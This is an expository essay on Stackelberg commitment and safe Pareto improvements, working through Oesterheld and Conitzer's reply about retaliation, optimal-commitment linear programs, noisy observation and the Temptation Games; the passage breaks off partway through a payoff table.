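# Stackelberg commitment and safe Pareto conditions: when a first mover should expect retaliation

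## The objection and the reply

In some games, one player can commit to an action before the others act. In the textbook example, two firms compete on quantity, and a firm that can fix its output first, in full view of its rival, may earn much more than it would if both decided at once. Such models are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A Stackelberg commitment is the one that gives the first mover the best result, assuming the second player then does whatever is best for himself.

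A first mover could also limit herself to commitments that leave every player at least as well off as they would have been had nobody made any special commitment. This is the safe Pareto condition, named after the term "Pareto improvement" for a change that makes nobody worse off. She does worse under this rule whenever her most profitable commitment would hurt the other side, so she needs a reason to follow it. One possible reason is fear of retaliation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) gave that reason in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, in reply to an objection they had raised against their own work. The exchange takes up only a few paragraphs of their paper and leaves the hard part unresolved.

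### Commitment in a small game

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a game with two actions for each player. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets one unit more from U than from D, so U strictly dominates D. Player 2 can work this out, and his best response to U is L, which gives him 1, whereas R would give him 0. They end at (U, L), with payoffs (1, 1).

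Player 1 can do better if she commits to an action and player 2 sees the commitment before he chooses. If she commits to D, his best response is R, and the payoffs are (2, 1). This doubles her payoff, even though U is better for her than D whatever he plays. Announcing D without committing to it would not work, because she would want to switch back to U at the last moment for one more unit, and he would foresee this and play L. Conitzer's model therefore requires that the first mover cannot backtrack and that the second player observes her commitment.

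She can do better still by committing to a lottery. Suppose she commits to playing U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, and player 2 sees the probabilities but not the draw. His expected payoff is 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so he plays R, and she gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the odds approach even, her payoff approaches 2.5. At exactly even odds he is indifferent between L and R. The usual convention, which *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) also follows, is that he breaks the tie in her favour, so the even lottery is her Stackelberg commitment. His payoff drops to about 0.5, compared with the 1 he would have had if nobody had committed.

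One can also model this as a sequential game and solve it by backward induction, which means finding the best move at the last step in each case and then working back in time (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player acts optimally at every point of the game, even at points that play never reaches. Suppose player 2 threatens to play L if player 1's lottery leaves him with less than 1. If she believed him, she would commit to plain D, and he would keep his 1. But the threat can't be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because once the lottery is in place, L gives him 0.49 and R gives him 0.51, so he would not carry it out. The dispute is over whether a real first mover may disregard such threats.

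### Representatives and an uncertain default

In Conitzer's game it is clear what would happen without commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider harder games. Each player delegates to a representative, such as a negotiator with an incentive contract or a piece of software, whose strategic judgement she trusts more than her own. The default is the outcome the representatives would reach under the ordinary instruction to play the game as well as possible.

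Their leading example concerns two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert lying between them. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or not. A country without an army invites invasion by a country with one, so raising an army strictly dominates, and only the choice between demanding and refraining remains. In a draft of December 2021 Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs for two armed countries:

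| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country prefers to demand if the other refrains, and to refrain if the other demands. This pattern is called Chicken. It has several Nash equilibria, in which each side best-responds to the other: Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains, or the reverse, or each demands with probability 1/4. Nothing in the table singles out one of them. If both representatives hold out for their favourite equilibrium, there is a war. A later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), calls the choice among equilibria "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

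This makes it hard to tell what counts as an improvement. Suppose a mediator proposes that both countries refrain, for a payoff of 1 each. If the representatives would each have demanded with probability 1/4, each country would have averaged 3/4, so the proposal is better on average for both. But if Aliceland would have demanded and Bobbesia refrained, Aliceland gets one unit less by accepting. Judging whether the proposal is better on average therefore requires probabilities for how the representatives would otherwise have played, and the players may not share any. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) list three obstacles in Chicken: it may be quite unclear how the players would play, the players may have conflicting beliefs, with each expecting the equilibrium that favours them, and even a player with modest expectations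 has an incentive to claim high ones as a bargaining ploy.

Conflicting expectations can prevent players from agreeing on any single outcome. In an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each expects a payoff close to 5, but no outcome gives them more than 7 in total.

An improvement with certainty can be established without the missing probabilities. In the desert case, the two countries tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. For the representatives, the new game has the same structure as the old one, so it is reasonable to expect them to play it the same way. Where one side would have demanded and the other refrained, this still happens, with the same payoffs. Where they would have gone to war, for −3 each, the unarmed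 representatives now make rival claims, which does the countries little actual harm and gives each a payoff of 1. Neither country does worse in any of the four possible defaults, however likely each one is.

Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Each country is certain to do at least as well as it would have under the default, though it may still get nothing, as Bobbesia does when it refrains and Aliceland demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer defend this strict standard by appeal to dominance. If someone has several models of how the representatives think but no probabilities over those models, the only widely accepted reason to prefer one option to another is that it does at least as well under every model and better under some.

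### Why not simply take the best deal?

The desert plan needs both countries. Each gives its instruction on condition that the other gives a matching one, since otherwise either could profit by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour. Either country can therefore block the plan, and would do so if the plan clearly left it below its default. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also look for SPIs that need a commitment from only one player, which they call unilateral. They find these particularly interesting because only one player has to be able to bind her representative, while the other can play in the ordinary way or even without a representative. This also exposes unilateral SPIs to the objection, because the other player cannot veto the commitment.

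The objection is that a player who alone can commit is in the position of a Stackelberg leader, or of the first mover in a sequential game, and can choose her commitment in the standard way. She works out how the other player would best-respond to each possible commitment and picks the one that gives her the highest payoff. The other player's default payoff plays no part in this calculation. Oesterheld and Conitzer apply this reasoning to their own example of a unilateral SPI, the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two robots share a resource. The first mover could simply bind her robot to the one action that suits her and leave the other side to adapt.

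The objection is hard to fault on its own terms. The safe Pareto condition only removes options from the first mover, so if the second player reliably best-responds, it cannot raise the first mover's payoff and may well lower it. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the best commitment that keeps player 2 at his default payoff of 1 is pure D, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, while the lottery gives her almost 2.5.

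The Stackelberg approach also makes the uncertain default much less of a problem. Once the first mover has bound her representative to a fixed action, a lone second player faces an ordinary decision, and the two sides have no equilibrium left to select. She only has to guess how one player will react to her commitment, rather than how two clever representatives would have resolved Chicken. (With several second players, equilibrium selection is a problem again. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that the Stackelberg literature then generally assumes that the followers will reach either the best or the worst equilibrium for the leader, and they doubt that it is safe to assume any particular equilibrium.) The argument for commitment now depends on the guess about the second player's reaction, which Oesterheld and Conitzer challenge in their reply.

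### What Oesterheld and Conitzer answer

Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that the Stackelberg view "is appropriate in many cases", but they deny that a first mover can always count on a best response. If her commitment forces an unfair payoff on the other player, she must often expect a hostile response, one that harms her even though another response would have given the other player at least as high a payoff.

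They give three arguments for this reply. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the second player next to nothing, yet in experiments people often settle on an equal split. Second players may also have committed to retaliate, either by instructing their representatives to punish "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves them worse off, or because a sense of fairness and an instinct for retribution already bind them, as seems to be true of many people. Finally, a second player who cannot commit may still care about his reputation, in which case he gains from being known to resist coercion and to go along with SPIs.

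Results from the ultimatum game describe how people behave. Prior commitment and reputation explain how a retaliatory policy could arise among otherwise self-interested players, but Oesterheld and Conitzer only sketch these explanations. They do not model either one in reply to the objection, or estimate how often a first mover would meet a retaliatory player.

The argument from prior commitment also changes the objection's assumption that only one player can commit. A second player with a credible policy of punishing unfair commitments has, in effect, moved first. Oesterheld and Conitzer can answer that the players may have different abilities to commit. The first mover can restrict her representative's actions and rewrite its goals, as an SPI requires, while the second player needs only a crude ability to retaliate. That seems a fair description of many quarrels between a sophisticated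 party and an angry one. But because the reply changes the facts of the case, the objection still stands when the second player cannot commit, has no reputation to protect and feels no resentment.

The reply also became stronger over time. When Oesterheld and Conitzer defined SPIs in a conference paper in May 2021, they included neither the unilateral kind nor the objection. They added both in the December draft, where they say that the Stackelberg view holds in many situations but that one can easily think of scenarios in which it fails. They mention prior commitments and reputation there, but not the ultimatum game. In their October 2022 journal article, they add the ultimatum game and write that first movers *often* need to consider a hostile response. Supporting this claim about frequency requires evidence about how actual second players behave, whereas a single plausible scenario would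 be enough to support the claim in the draft.

### Three kinds of second player

The first mover might face a player who always best-responds, a conditional retaliator, or an unconditional opponent. The conditional retaliator best-responds as long as the commitment leaves him at or above some threshold, and turns hostile when it pushes him below it. The unconditional opponent does whatever hurts the first mover most, no matter what she has done. The three treat her differently in Conitzer's game. In the table, the retaliator's threshold is his default payoff of 1, and the lottery is the one with probability 0.51 on D.

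| Player 1 commits to | Always best-responds | Conditional retaliator | Unconditional opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | L: 1, 1 | L: 1, 1 | L: 1, 1 |
| D | R: 2, 1 | R: 2, 1 | L: 0, 0 |
| the lottery | R: 2.49, 0.51 | L: 0.49, 0.49 | L: 0.49, 0.49 |

Against a player who always best-responds, the lottery is the right choice, and following the safe Pareto condition loses the first mover half a unit. The condition doesn't help against an unconditional opponent either, since he will punish plain D, which did him no harm, as readily as the lottery. Against him, she should act like the very conservative player Conitzer describes in his discussion of games where one player's gain is the other's loss. That player expects her opponent always to find the response that is worst for her, so she picks her maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. Here that strategy is U, which guarantees her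 1. Only against the conditional retaliator is it best for her to commit to D and leave player 2 his default payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer and their imagined objector can agree on every entry in this table, but they differ over how common the conditional retaliator is and what sets him off.

The reply doesn't make clear what would trigger retaliation. Oesterheld and Conitzer refer to "unfair" payoffs in one place and to commitments that leave the other player "worse off" in another, and these can differ. Plain D gives player 2 the same payoff as the default, while player 1 takes the entire gain. Player 2 has no complaint if he compares his payoff with the default, but if he thinks gains should be shared, he might feel cheated, and the safe Pareto condition would then not protect player 1 from retaliation. The ultimatum game, as Oesterheld and Conitzer present it, can't decide between the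 two readings, because they describe the equal split as the symmetric equilibrium of the game's simultaneous version, so the fair outcome is also a natural candidate for the default.

SPI researchers have not settled how second players will react either. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, lists this as an open question in its research agenda. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, each player individually prefers to take part in an SPI, but their proof assumes that all players commit independently. It also relies on what the agenda calls "non-punishment assumptions", which roughly means that a player who offers an SPI must not expect those who decline it to bargain harder because she offered it. In unpublished work, the group found that the core of the argument does not seem to depend on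 simultaneous commitment. It wants to check this more carefully, since the incentives plausibly change when one side commits first.

Retaliation also lowers player 2's own payoff, and in Conitzer's game the size of that loss varies a great deal. If player 2 answers the lottery with L, he gives up 0.02 and player 1 loses two units. If he answers plain D with L, player 1 again loses two units, but player 2 gives up 1, his entire payoff. A second player with only a mild taste for revenge, or a modest interest in his reputation, might well retaliate against the lottery but not against plain D.

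## What commitment gains when the second player best-responds

A first mover, usually called the leader, has good reason to take the Stackelberg approach and commit to a strategy if she can count on the second player, the follower, to best-respond. By committing, she can do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and if there is only one follower, a computer can find her best commitment quickly. Her advantage also depends on how well the follower can observe the commitment and how precisely she can make it, so she can lose that advantage even if he isn't hostile.

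### Finding the best commitment

The standard method comes from the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who published it in 2006 in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*. Their example has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Each of the leader's payoffs is one unit higher than in Conitzer's later game, and the follower's are the same, so the incentives are unchanged. The default is still (U, L), with payoffs (2, 1), and committing to D changes the payoffs to (3, 1).

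Conitzer and Sandholm check whether a lottery would do better by taking the follower's actions one at a time. For each action, they look for the lottery that gives the leader the highest expected payoff among those to which that action is a best response. Let p be the probability that the leader plays U.

Suppose she wants him to play R. He expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. She then gets 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where she gets 3.5. If she wants him to play L, p has to be at least 1/2. She then gets 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1, where she gets 2. She therefore commits to the even lottery, which gives the follower an expected payoff of 0.5, half his default.

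Larger games work the same way. The leader's and the follower's payoffs are u(s, t) and v(s, t) when she plays s and he plays t, and she commits to playing s with probability p(s). For a given t, she chooses the probabilities that maximise the sum of p(s)u(s, t) over all her actions s, subject to t being a best response. This means that the sum of p(s)v(s, t) must be at least as large as the sum of p(s)v(s, t′) for every other action t′. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. The leader solves one such program for each of the follower's actions. Some may have no solution, because no choice of probabilities makes that action a best response. She picks the solution with the highest payoff among the rest.

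### When the follower is indifferent

If the leader commits to even odds, the follower gets 0.5 whatever he does. She gets 3.5 if he chooses R, but only 1.5 if he chooses L, which is less than her default payoff of 2.

In this game she can avoid the problem at little loss to her payoff by playing U slightly less than half the time, so that he strictly prefers R. But if he breaks ties against her, she can get as close as she likes to 3.5 without reaching it, so she has no best commitment. The convention that he breaks ties in her favour removes this problem.

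In some games the leader cannot break the follower's tie by changing her commitment. Suppose two of the follower's actions always give him the same payoff, but one is much worse for the leader. No lottery over her own actions will make him prefer the one that is better for her, so she can only count on the worse result, unless she can pay him a little to choose as she wishes.

A follower who breaks a tie against the leader counts as hostile under Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, even though he loses nothing by doing so. The leader can protect herself somewhat by lowering p below 1/2. If he then retaliates by playing L instead of R, he loses 1 − 2p and she loses 2. Each time she lowers p by 0.1, she gives up 0.1 and raises his loss from retaliating by 0.2. How far she should lower it depends on how likely he is to retaliate. If he would punish the even lottery more than a quarter of the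 time but never plain D, she does better with plain D than with the even lottery.

### Commitment compared with simultaneous play

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, she can always do at least as well as in her favourite Nash equilibrium by committing to the strategy she plays in it. His equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so he will choose either that or another best response that is at least as good for her. This requires that she can commit to randomising. Suppose she hides a coin in one hand and he wins it if he guesses the hand. If she commits to the left hand, he wins the coin every time, whereas without commitment she would keep it half the time.

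In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir extend the comparison to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution both players know and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither can gain by disobeying. A mediator can reach outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows, but von Stengel and Zamir find that the leader still does at least as well by committing. They compare whole sets of payoffs because the game with commitment can have more than one equilibrium when ties persist.

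*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives an easy proof that a leader who can commit does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. It merges the separate linear programs into one, in which the leader assigns probabilities to pairs of actions. She draws a pair, plays her part and recommends the other part to the follower. The only constraint is that he must want to follow the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium also requires that she want to play her own part. Commitment removes that requirement, so she chooses from a larger set of distributions, and her best choice can't be worse. With a single follower, she gains nothing from the recommendations themselves. Each one goes with a lottery over her own actions, and she may as well commit to the most profitable of these lotteries from the start.

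Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, since the followers then play a game among themselves. Even with one follower, the leader's best commitment can be hard to compute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader also promise payments, and show that finding her best commitment is NP-hard if the follower has private information about his own preferences. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. The Stackelberg approach is best supported when the leader faces one follower and knows his payoffs.

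### What happens to the follower

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, committing to D raises the players' combined payoff from 3 to 4. Committing to the even lottery instead leaves the total at 4 but shifts half a unit from the follower to the leader.

Other followers benefit from the leader's commitment. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) studies games between two firms in identical positions. It assumes that there is a single symmetric Nash equilibrium and that a best-responding firm's payoff moves in only one direction as its rival's choice increases. Under these conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would under simultaneous play.

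Under price competition, commitment can benefit both firms. Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one commits first, it charges about 4.29 and earns 32.1, while the follower charges about 4.07 and earns 33.2. In the usual model of quantity competition, the follower responds to the leader's larger output by cutting its own, and earns less than it would if both firms chose at the same time.

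If the simultaneous equilibrium is the default, the safe Pareto condition doesn't reduce the leader's profit in the first kind of duopoly, because her most profitable commitment already benefits the follower. In the second kind, her most profitable commitment always violates the condition. Von Stengel also suggests, in the 2003 version of his paper, that it is difficult to let the firms choose when to move. Both firms would rather wait if the follower earns more than the leader, and both want to go first if the follower earns less than under simultaneous play.

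The harm to the follower can also vary between games that look identical to a leader who only wants to predict his response. She predicts it by comparing his payoffs from different actions, and these comparisons don't change if he gets three units more whenever she plays U, whatever he does. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) uses an example that illustrates this. Turocy's *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (2016) gives the payoffs, which are Conitzer and Sandholm's with 2 added to each of the leader's payoffs, 3 to the follower's when she plays U, and 1 to the follower's when she plays D.

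| | Conitzer and Sandholm's game | Bagwell's game |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Leader commits to D | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Leader commits to the even lottery | 3.5, 0.5 | 5.5, 2.5 |

The linear programs have the same solutions in both games, so a leader who follows them will choose the even lottery. But if she commits to plain D, the follower loses nothing in Conitzer and Sandholm's game, while in Bagwell's he loses half his payoff and would be better off with the lottery. If his reaction depends on how much he has lost, a leader who has only worked out his best response lacks the information she needs.

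### Adding payments

A leader who can commit to actions can often commit to payments too, as an employer does when she sets both the rules of the workplace and the bonuses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld allow her to promise the follower a payment that depends on the outcome of the game. In their example, the leader chooses between Top and Bottom, and the follower has three actions. The leader's payoff again comes first:

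| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Follower plays Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Follower plays Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader always does better with Bottom than with Top, so under simultaneous play she chooses Bottom, the follower chooses Middle, and the payoffs are (0, 2). She would like him to play Left. Payments alone would be too expensive, because if she is sure to play Bottom, she has to pay him 2 to make Left as good as Middle, which is all she would gain. A lottery between Top and Bottom would not be enough on its own either, because Right is as good for him as Left if she plays Top, and better if she plays Bottom.

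She does better by combining a mixed strategy with a promised payment. She commits to Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promises to pay him 1 if the outcome is (Bottom, Left). Left, Middle and Right then each give him 2/3 on average, since the risk of Top has made Middle less attractive. He breaks the tie in her favour, and she gets 1/3 instead of 0. Finding such a commitment is no harder than before, because she only adds one variable, the follower's expected payment, to each linear program.

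In this game, the follower's payoff falls from 2 to 2/3 even though the leader pays him. She uses the lottery to make his favourite option worse, then pays him just enough to accept another. No outcome gives the players more than 2 in total, and a payment only moves payoff from one to the other, so anything the leader gains must come out of the follower's default payoff of 2. In a game where her commitment increases the total, she could use payments to compensate him, but if he simply best-responds, she has no reason to pay more than it takes to get the response she wants.

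### When the follower cannot see clearly

Committing to a lottery helps the leader only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the draw. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if he sees her action before choosing his own, she might as well not randomise. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, her best commitment would then be to play D with certainty, which leaves him with his default payoff.

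The second player may also know less than the theory requires. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), Conitzer discusses security games, in which a defender commits to a random pattern of protection. The usual justification for the Stackelberg model is that the attacker can watch the defender repeatedly and learn the probabilities before he acts. If he can't observe her, Conitzer argues, a Nash or correlated equilibrium would be the more natural solution. Conitzer studies the cases in between, where the attacker sees some aspects of her behaviour but not others.

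Even an attacker who watches carefully may get the probabilities slightly wrong. Suppose that the leader in the two-by-two game plays U with probability 0.49, and that the follower estimates this probability from 100 earlier draws. About 38 per cent of the time, he will by chance have seen more U than D, and will respond with L. Her payoff then averages about 2.7 overall, less than she would get by always playing D. If she lowers the probability of U to 0.4, he makes this mistake less than 2 per cent of the time, and her average rises to nearly 3.4. She therefore needs to leave a margin for his errors even when she has no reason to fear his resentment.

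Bagwell raised a more basic problem, which also affects commitments to a single action. Suppose the leader can choose only U or D, and the follower sees her choice correctly 99 per cent of the time. There is no equilibrium in which she always plays D. If there were, the follower would know that she plays D, so if he saw U, he would conclude that he had misread the signal and still play R. She could then gain one unit by switching to U. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the default, (U, L). Bagwell concludes that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

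In reply to Bagwell, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) show in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that his conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. If the leader plays D with probability 0.99 and the signal is 99 per cent reliable, a follower who sees U is equally likely to be seeing a real U or a false signal. He is therefore indifferent between his replies, and if he answers that signal with R 49 per cent of the time, she is indifferent too. She gets about 2.99, almost the 3 she would get under perfect observation. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists in Bagwell's game as long as the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate. Bagwell's equilibrium also survives, as does a third in which she rarely plays D. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore offer a theory of how players select among equilibria, and it favours the one close to the Stackelberg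 outcome.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. The leader's payoffs were Conitzer and Sandholm's multiplied by 1.6. In each version of the experiment, twenty leaders played five rounds, never meeting the same follower twice. With perfect observation, 15 of the 20 committed to the equivalent of D in the first round and 14 in the last. With 1 per cent noise, the number rose from 13 to 19, and with 10 per cent noise it rose from 7 to 14. Noise made leaders less likely to commit at first, but they moved towards commitment with experience, the opposite of what Bagwell's argument predicts. In the published version, which covers four levels of noise instead of three, Huck and Müller again found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

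The experiment fits van Damme and Hurkens's theory less well in the followers' behaviour. With 1 per cent noise, followers should have disregarded a signal of U almost half the time, but by Huck and Müller's figures they did so in only 4 of 18 cases. People may simply believe what they see, which is enough to make commitment worthwhile. Even with perfect observation, not every follower best-responded. They punished 8 of the 77 commitments to D, giving up two-thirds of their own payoff each time. D had already halved that payoff relative to the default, as in Bagwell's example.

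Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, commitment also loses its value if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is sure what the leader will do won't pay to check, and if he doesn't check, she gains nothing by committing. But Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational, so that they choose better actions more often but make mistakes, because the leader's behaviour is then uncertain enough to be worth observing. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) similarly finds that in contests where the follower decides how much to spend on a more precise signal, an equilibrium in which players randomise preserves the full value of commitment. In Bagwell's and in Morgan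 and Várdy's models, commitment loses its value because the follower is certain what the leader will do, and he is unlikely to be that certain in practice.

### When the leader can only rule some actions out

So far the leader could commit to any action, but often she can only narrow her options. For example, a fishing company that sends out a certain number of boats commits to catching no more than they can hold, but its competitors don't know how much it will actually catch. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which the leader publicly picks one set of actions from a given list, and then both players choose their actions at the same time.

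With this limited power, she can do worse than with none. In one of their examples, two identical firms choose quantities, and each would produce 5/11 and earn about 0.124 if neither could commit. If the leader could commit to any quantity, she would earn 0.4. But she can commit only by choosing whether to buy new equipment. If she does, she will produce more than 1/8 and at most 1/3. If she doesn't, she can produce up to 1/8 with her old equipment or more than 1/3 by outsourcing.

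Suppose she keeps the old equipment. The follower might expect her to produce 1/8 and respond with a large output. She would then like to produce about 0.23, but that lies in the gap, so her best available output is 1/8, as he expected, and she earns only 0.024. If she fears this outcome, she will buy the new equipment, produce 1/3 and earn 0.081, about a third less than if she had never had to choose.

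The result depends on her pessimism about what follows if she keeps the old equipment. That subgame has a second equilibrium, in which both firms produce 5/11. If the players always reached the equilibrium she prefers, limited commitment could not hurt her. It also cannot hurt her if her options divide all her actions into intervals without gaps or overlaps. In the final version of their paper, *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2024), Bizzotto and colleagues add that if she can choose not to commit, she can guarantee at least her lowest payoff from simultaneous play.

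Limited commitments of this kind are common when people delegate. For example, a principal might forbid her representative certain actions but leave the choice among the rest to his judgement. The other side still has to guess how he will play, so the players still face the equilibrium selection problem that a fully specified commitment would have removed.

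## How one player can meet the safe Pareto condition

A unilateral SPI is also a limited commitment, since the first mover only narrows her representative's options. To ensure that the remaining uncertainty leaves nobody worse off, she also changes the representative's goals so that the new game has the same structure as the old one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this works in the Complicated Temptation Game. Their proof relies on two assumptions about how representatives play, and the second player's payoffs must also fit the shared structure.

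### The formal definitions

Let Γ be the original game, in which each player i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a utility function uᵢ. The players can have their representatives play a different game Γˢ instead, which they make from Γ by removing actions, changing the representatives' utilities, or both. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the representatives reach when they play Γ. The players can't predict it, so Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as a random variable. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

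uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i, with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. The functions uᵢ on both sides are the players' own utilities, which they use to judge the result. The changed utilities only set what the representatives aim for.

An SPI is unilateral if it changes the actions Aᵢ and utilities uᵢ of only one player's representative. DiGiovanni and colleagues define SPIs more broadly in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Under their definition, any change to the players' strategies counts as an SPI if it leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

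The definition compares two games, but the representatives will play only one. Proving that Γˢ is an SPI therefore requires knowing how play in one game relates to play in the other, for instance that the representatives would reach outcome b in Γˢ whenever they would have reached a in Γ. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this relation an outcome correspondence and prove that Γˢ is an SPI exactly when some outcome correspondence never lowers any player's payoff. This nearly restates the definition, so the argument for any particular SPI depends on the assumptions used to establish the correspondence.

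### What the proofs assume

The first assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play. One can apply it repeatedly, since removing one player's action may make one of the other player's actions dominated. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that game theorists have rarely questioned this step and that no Nash equilibrium uses an action it removes. But they add that it is plausible only if the representatives play the game once and make no commitments of their own. For example, in Conitzer's two-by-two game, a player who can commit should choose D even though it is strictly dominated.

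The assumption can't cover weakly dominated actions, where another action is never worse and sometimes better. In some games, the order of removing such actions determines which single outcome remains. For those games, the extended assumption would imply that the representatives reach no outcome at all.

The second assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if each player's actions in the first can be paired with their actions in the second so that the player's payoffs differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. If φ(a) is the counterpart of outcome a, then u′ᵢ(φ(a)) = mᵢuᵢ(a) + bᵢ for every player i, with mᵢ positive. Representatives who would have reached a in the first game would reach φ(a) in the second. The assumption applies only to games with no strictly dominated actions left.

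The actions can sometimes be paired in several ways. For example, rock–paper–scissors is isomorphic to itself if rock stands for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock, but someone who plays rock is not playing paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that one of the pairings holds. They prove that if one pairing leaves nobody worse off, they all do, so it doesn't matter which one holds.

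The argument that the two assumptions are consistent uses a thought experiment in which each representative owns a book with one page for every possible structure of a game without dominated actions. Each page lists a recommended action. A representative who removes the dominated actions, looks up the right page and translates the recommendation back into the game at hand will satisfy both assumptions. The recommendations needn't be good, so the assumptions require representatives to be consistent across games but not skilled at coordinating.

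### When a plain commitment is enough

In the simple Temptation Game, player 1's robot can steal a shared resource (T) or refrain (R), and player 2's robot can control access tightly (C) or allow free access (F). Player 1 does better with T whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can therefore rule out R, and then prefers C, so the players end up at (T, C) with payoffs (1, 2).

Suppose player 1 tells her robot to play R. Player 2's best response is then F, and the payoffs are (4, 4). The proof that this is an SPI needs only the first assumption, because in both games removing dominated actions leaves a single outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that much simpler theories of commitment lead to the same choice, since (R, F) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium if player 1 moves first in a sequential game.

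The two approaches agree here only if player 1 has to commit to a single action. Since T strictly dominates R, stealing from a robot that allows free access gives her more than 4. If she could commit to a lottery, she would add a small chance of T, low enough that F remained player 2's best response. Whenever the lottery selected T, player 2 would get less than his default payoff of 2.

### The Complicated Temptation Game

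In the Complicated Temptation Game, each robot also has to choose between two projects. The robots work better together, but player 1 prefers Project 1 and player 2 prefers Project 2. The table gives the payoffs from the December 2021 draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer, with the project numbers swapped to match their journal article. For example, T1 means player 1's robot works on Project 1 and steals, and F2 means player 2's robot works on Project 2 and allows free access.

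| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| T2 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| R1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| R2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

T1 gives player 1 more than R1 in every column, and T2 gives her more than R2, so dominance eliminates R1 and R2. Against a robot that steals, C1 is always better for player 2 than F1, and C2 is better than F2. This leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner. The robots will quarrel over the resource by default, but dominance doesn't determine which project they will work on, or whether they will work on the same one.

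For the unilateral SPI, player 1 restricts her robot to R1 and R2. She also gives it new utilities for the outcomes with free access: 4 for (R1, F1), 1 for (R1, F2), 1 for (R2, F1) and 2 for (R2, F2). Player 2 changes nothing. Since he now gets 0 from tight control, F1 dominates C1 and F2 dominates C2. The remaining game has these payoffs, with the new utilities of player 1's robot first:

| | F1 | F2 |
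|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
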